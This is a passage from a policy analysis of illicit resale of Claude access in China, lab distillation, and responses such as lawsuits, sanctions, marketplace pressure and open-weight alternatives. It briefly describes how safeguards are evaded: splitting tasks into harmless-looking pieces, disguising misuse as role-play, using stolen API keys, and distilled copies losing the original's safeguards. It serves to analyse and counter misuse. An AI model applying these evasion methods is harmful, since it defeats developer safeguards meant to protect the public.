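This method also depends on the developer recognising dangerous requests. That is feasible for some biology requests and for requests to find new software flaws. It is much less feasible for the fake dating apps, whose conversations with Claude looked like ordinary role-play, or for an attacker who splits a task into harmless-looking pieces. The method does nothing about distillation, because a laboratory seeking training data mostly makes requests that any customer is allowed to make.

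### Suing sellers and removing their listings

Microsoft has shown that a developer's cloud partner can take resellers to court. In December 2024 it sued a group that had used stolen API keys to access its Azure OpenAI service and sold that access to others, with instructions for producing harmful images. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and described others in the group blaming each other after the seizure.

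That is a success, but Microsoft had advantages that Anthropic would lack against most transfer stations. Stealing keys is a crime almost everywhere, and the group depended on a website that an American court could reach. Someone who splits a paid subscription among 30 programmers in Shenzhen has mainly broken a contract. Anthropic would have to identify that person and then persuade a Chinese court to enforce the terms of a company that refuses to do business in China.

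The Chinese authorities could close transfer stations for operating without registration, but Qian writes that the government is "not today especially motivated" to stop developers from using American models. It has even less reason to stop them while Washington is accusing Chinese companies of theft.

Sanctions would reach further than a lawsuit. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee approved in April 2026, would require the government to identify "fraudulent account network providers" as well as the laboratories they supply. The president could then freeze their property and forbid Americans to deal with them. Sanctions might barely affect the Chinese apps through which transfer stations take payment, but the stations' suppliers also need foreign bank cards, phone numbers and servers. The bill had not passed by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation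 in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to adopt it.

Cloud companies have complained about the work the bill would create for them. If the government listed a Chinese laboratory, American platforms would have to screen customers for links to it. Firms that had built products on that laboratory's open models would also face awkward legal questions.

Government action is slow as well. Commerce officials spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, for suspected chip smuggling before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Commerce didn't add the company to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms named on it, until 23 November 2026. By contrast, a supplier can replace a banned Claude account within 24 hours. Penalties that take a year make sense against a large company with property and a reputation to lose, or against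 the few suppliers that many resellers share, but they make little sense against one of the six token sellers in a Beijing office building.

Putting pressure on marketplaces is cheaper and quicker. Singapore's experience with Carousell suggests that checking sellers can reduce fraud even when some of them evade the checks. But Claude has been on sale on Taobao, China's largest shopping site, since 2025, even though both the platform and the government supposedly censor such listings. Experienced buyers would also follow sellers to Telegram. Occasional users, who would lose Taobao's refunds and reviews if they went elsewhere, are the most likely to give up, but they are also the least dangerous customers.

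### If open models are good enough

All of these measures would matter less if people could download a model as good as Claude. Developers of open-weight models publish the model itself, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The developer has no account to ban and can't withdraw copies or see how people use them. The British cyber agency found attackers already using cheap open models, and requests on the Russian platform Kodik have moved heavily towards Chinese ones.

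Yet the resale market is good evidence that open models aren't a full substitute. Liu keeps paying for new Claude accounts, although Chinese models are legal, cheaper and easy to get. Some of the attackers in the British report bought access from illicit resellers when they could have used a free model. They may have been paying for convenience, since running a large open model takes expensive hardware, but other companies host these models at low cost.

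Qian estimated that Chinese models were six to nine months behind American ones. If that gap holds, even a perfect block on Claude would only delay access to a given capability by that long. The value of the delay depends on how people use it. Software companies can find and fix flaws before attackers have a model that can exploit them. For help with making a dangerous virus, the delay is worth much less unless governments use it to prepare vaccines or control laboratory supplies, because the same help will be just as dangerous when an open model can provide it.

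The gap also depends on the controls. Some Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accuses of distillation publish their models, and Anthropic warns that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A laboratory with a few thousand false accounts could therefore give banned users a version of the model they were barred from using. Kratsios concedes in his memo that copied models don't match the original's full performance. The public record also doesn't show how much any one laboratory depends on distillation, as Just Security's article notes, so nobody can say how many months a perfect block would add to the gap. Still, the risk of such copies is a reason to put stopping distillation ahead of chasing individual programmers.

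Open models could also make the remaining evaders easier to catch. In the earlier example of a reseller with 100 customers, one customer's suspicious requests made up 0.1% of the traffic. If 90 of the harmless customers switched to a good, cheap open model, the same requests would make up 1%. With only 10 customers left, the reseller would also have to charge each of them more or buy fewer replacement accounts.
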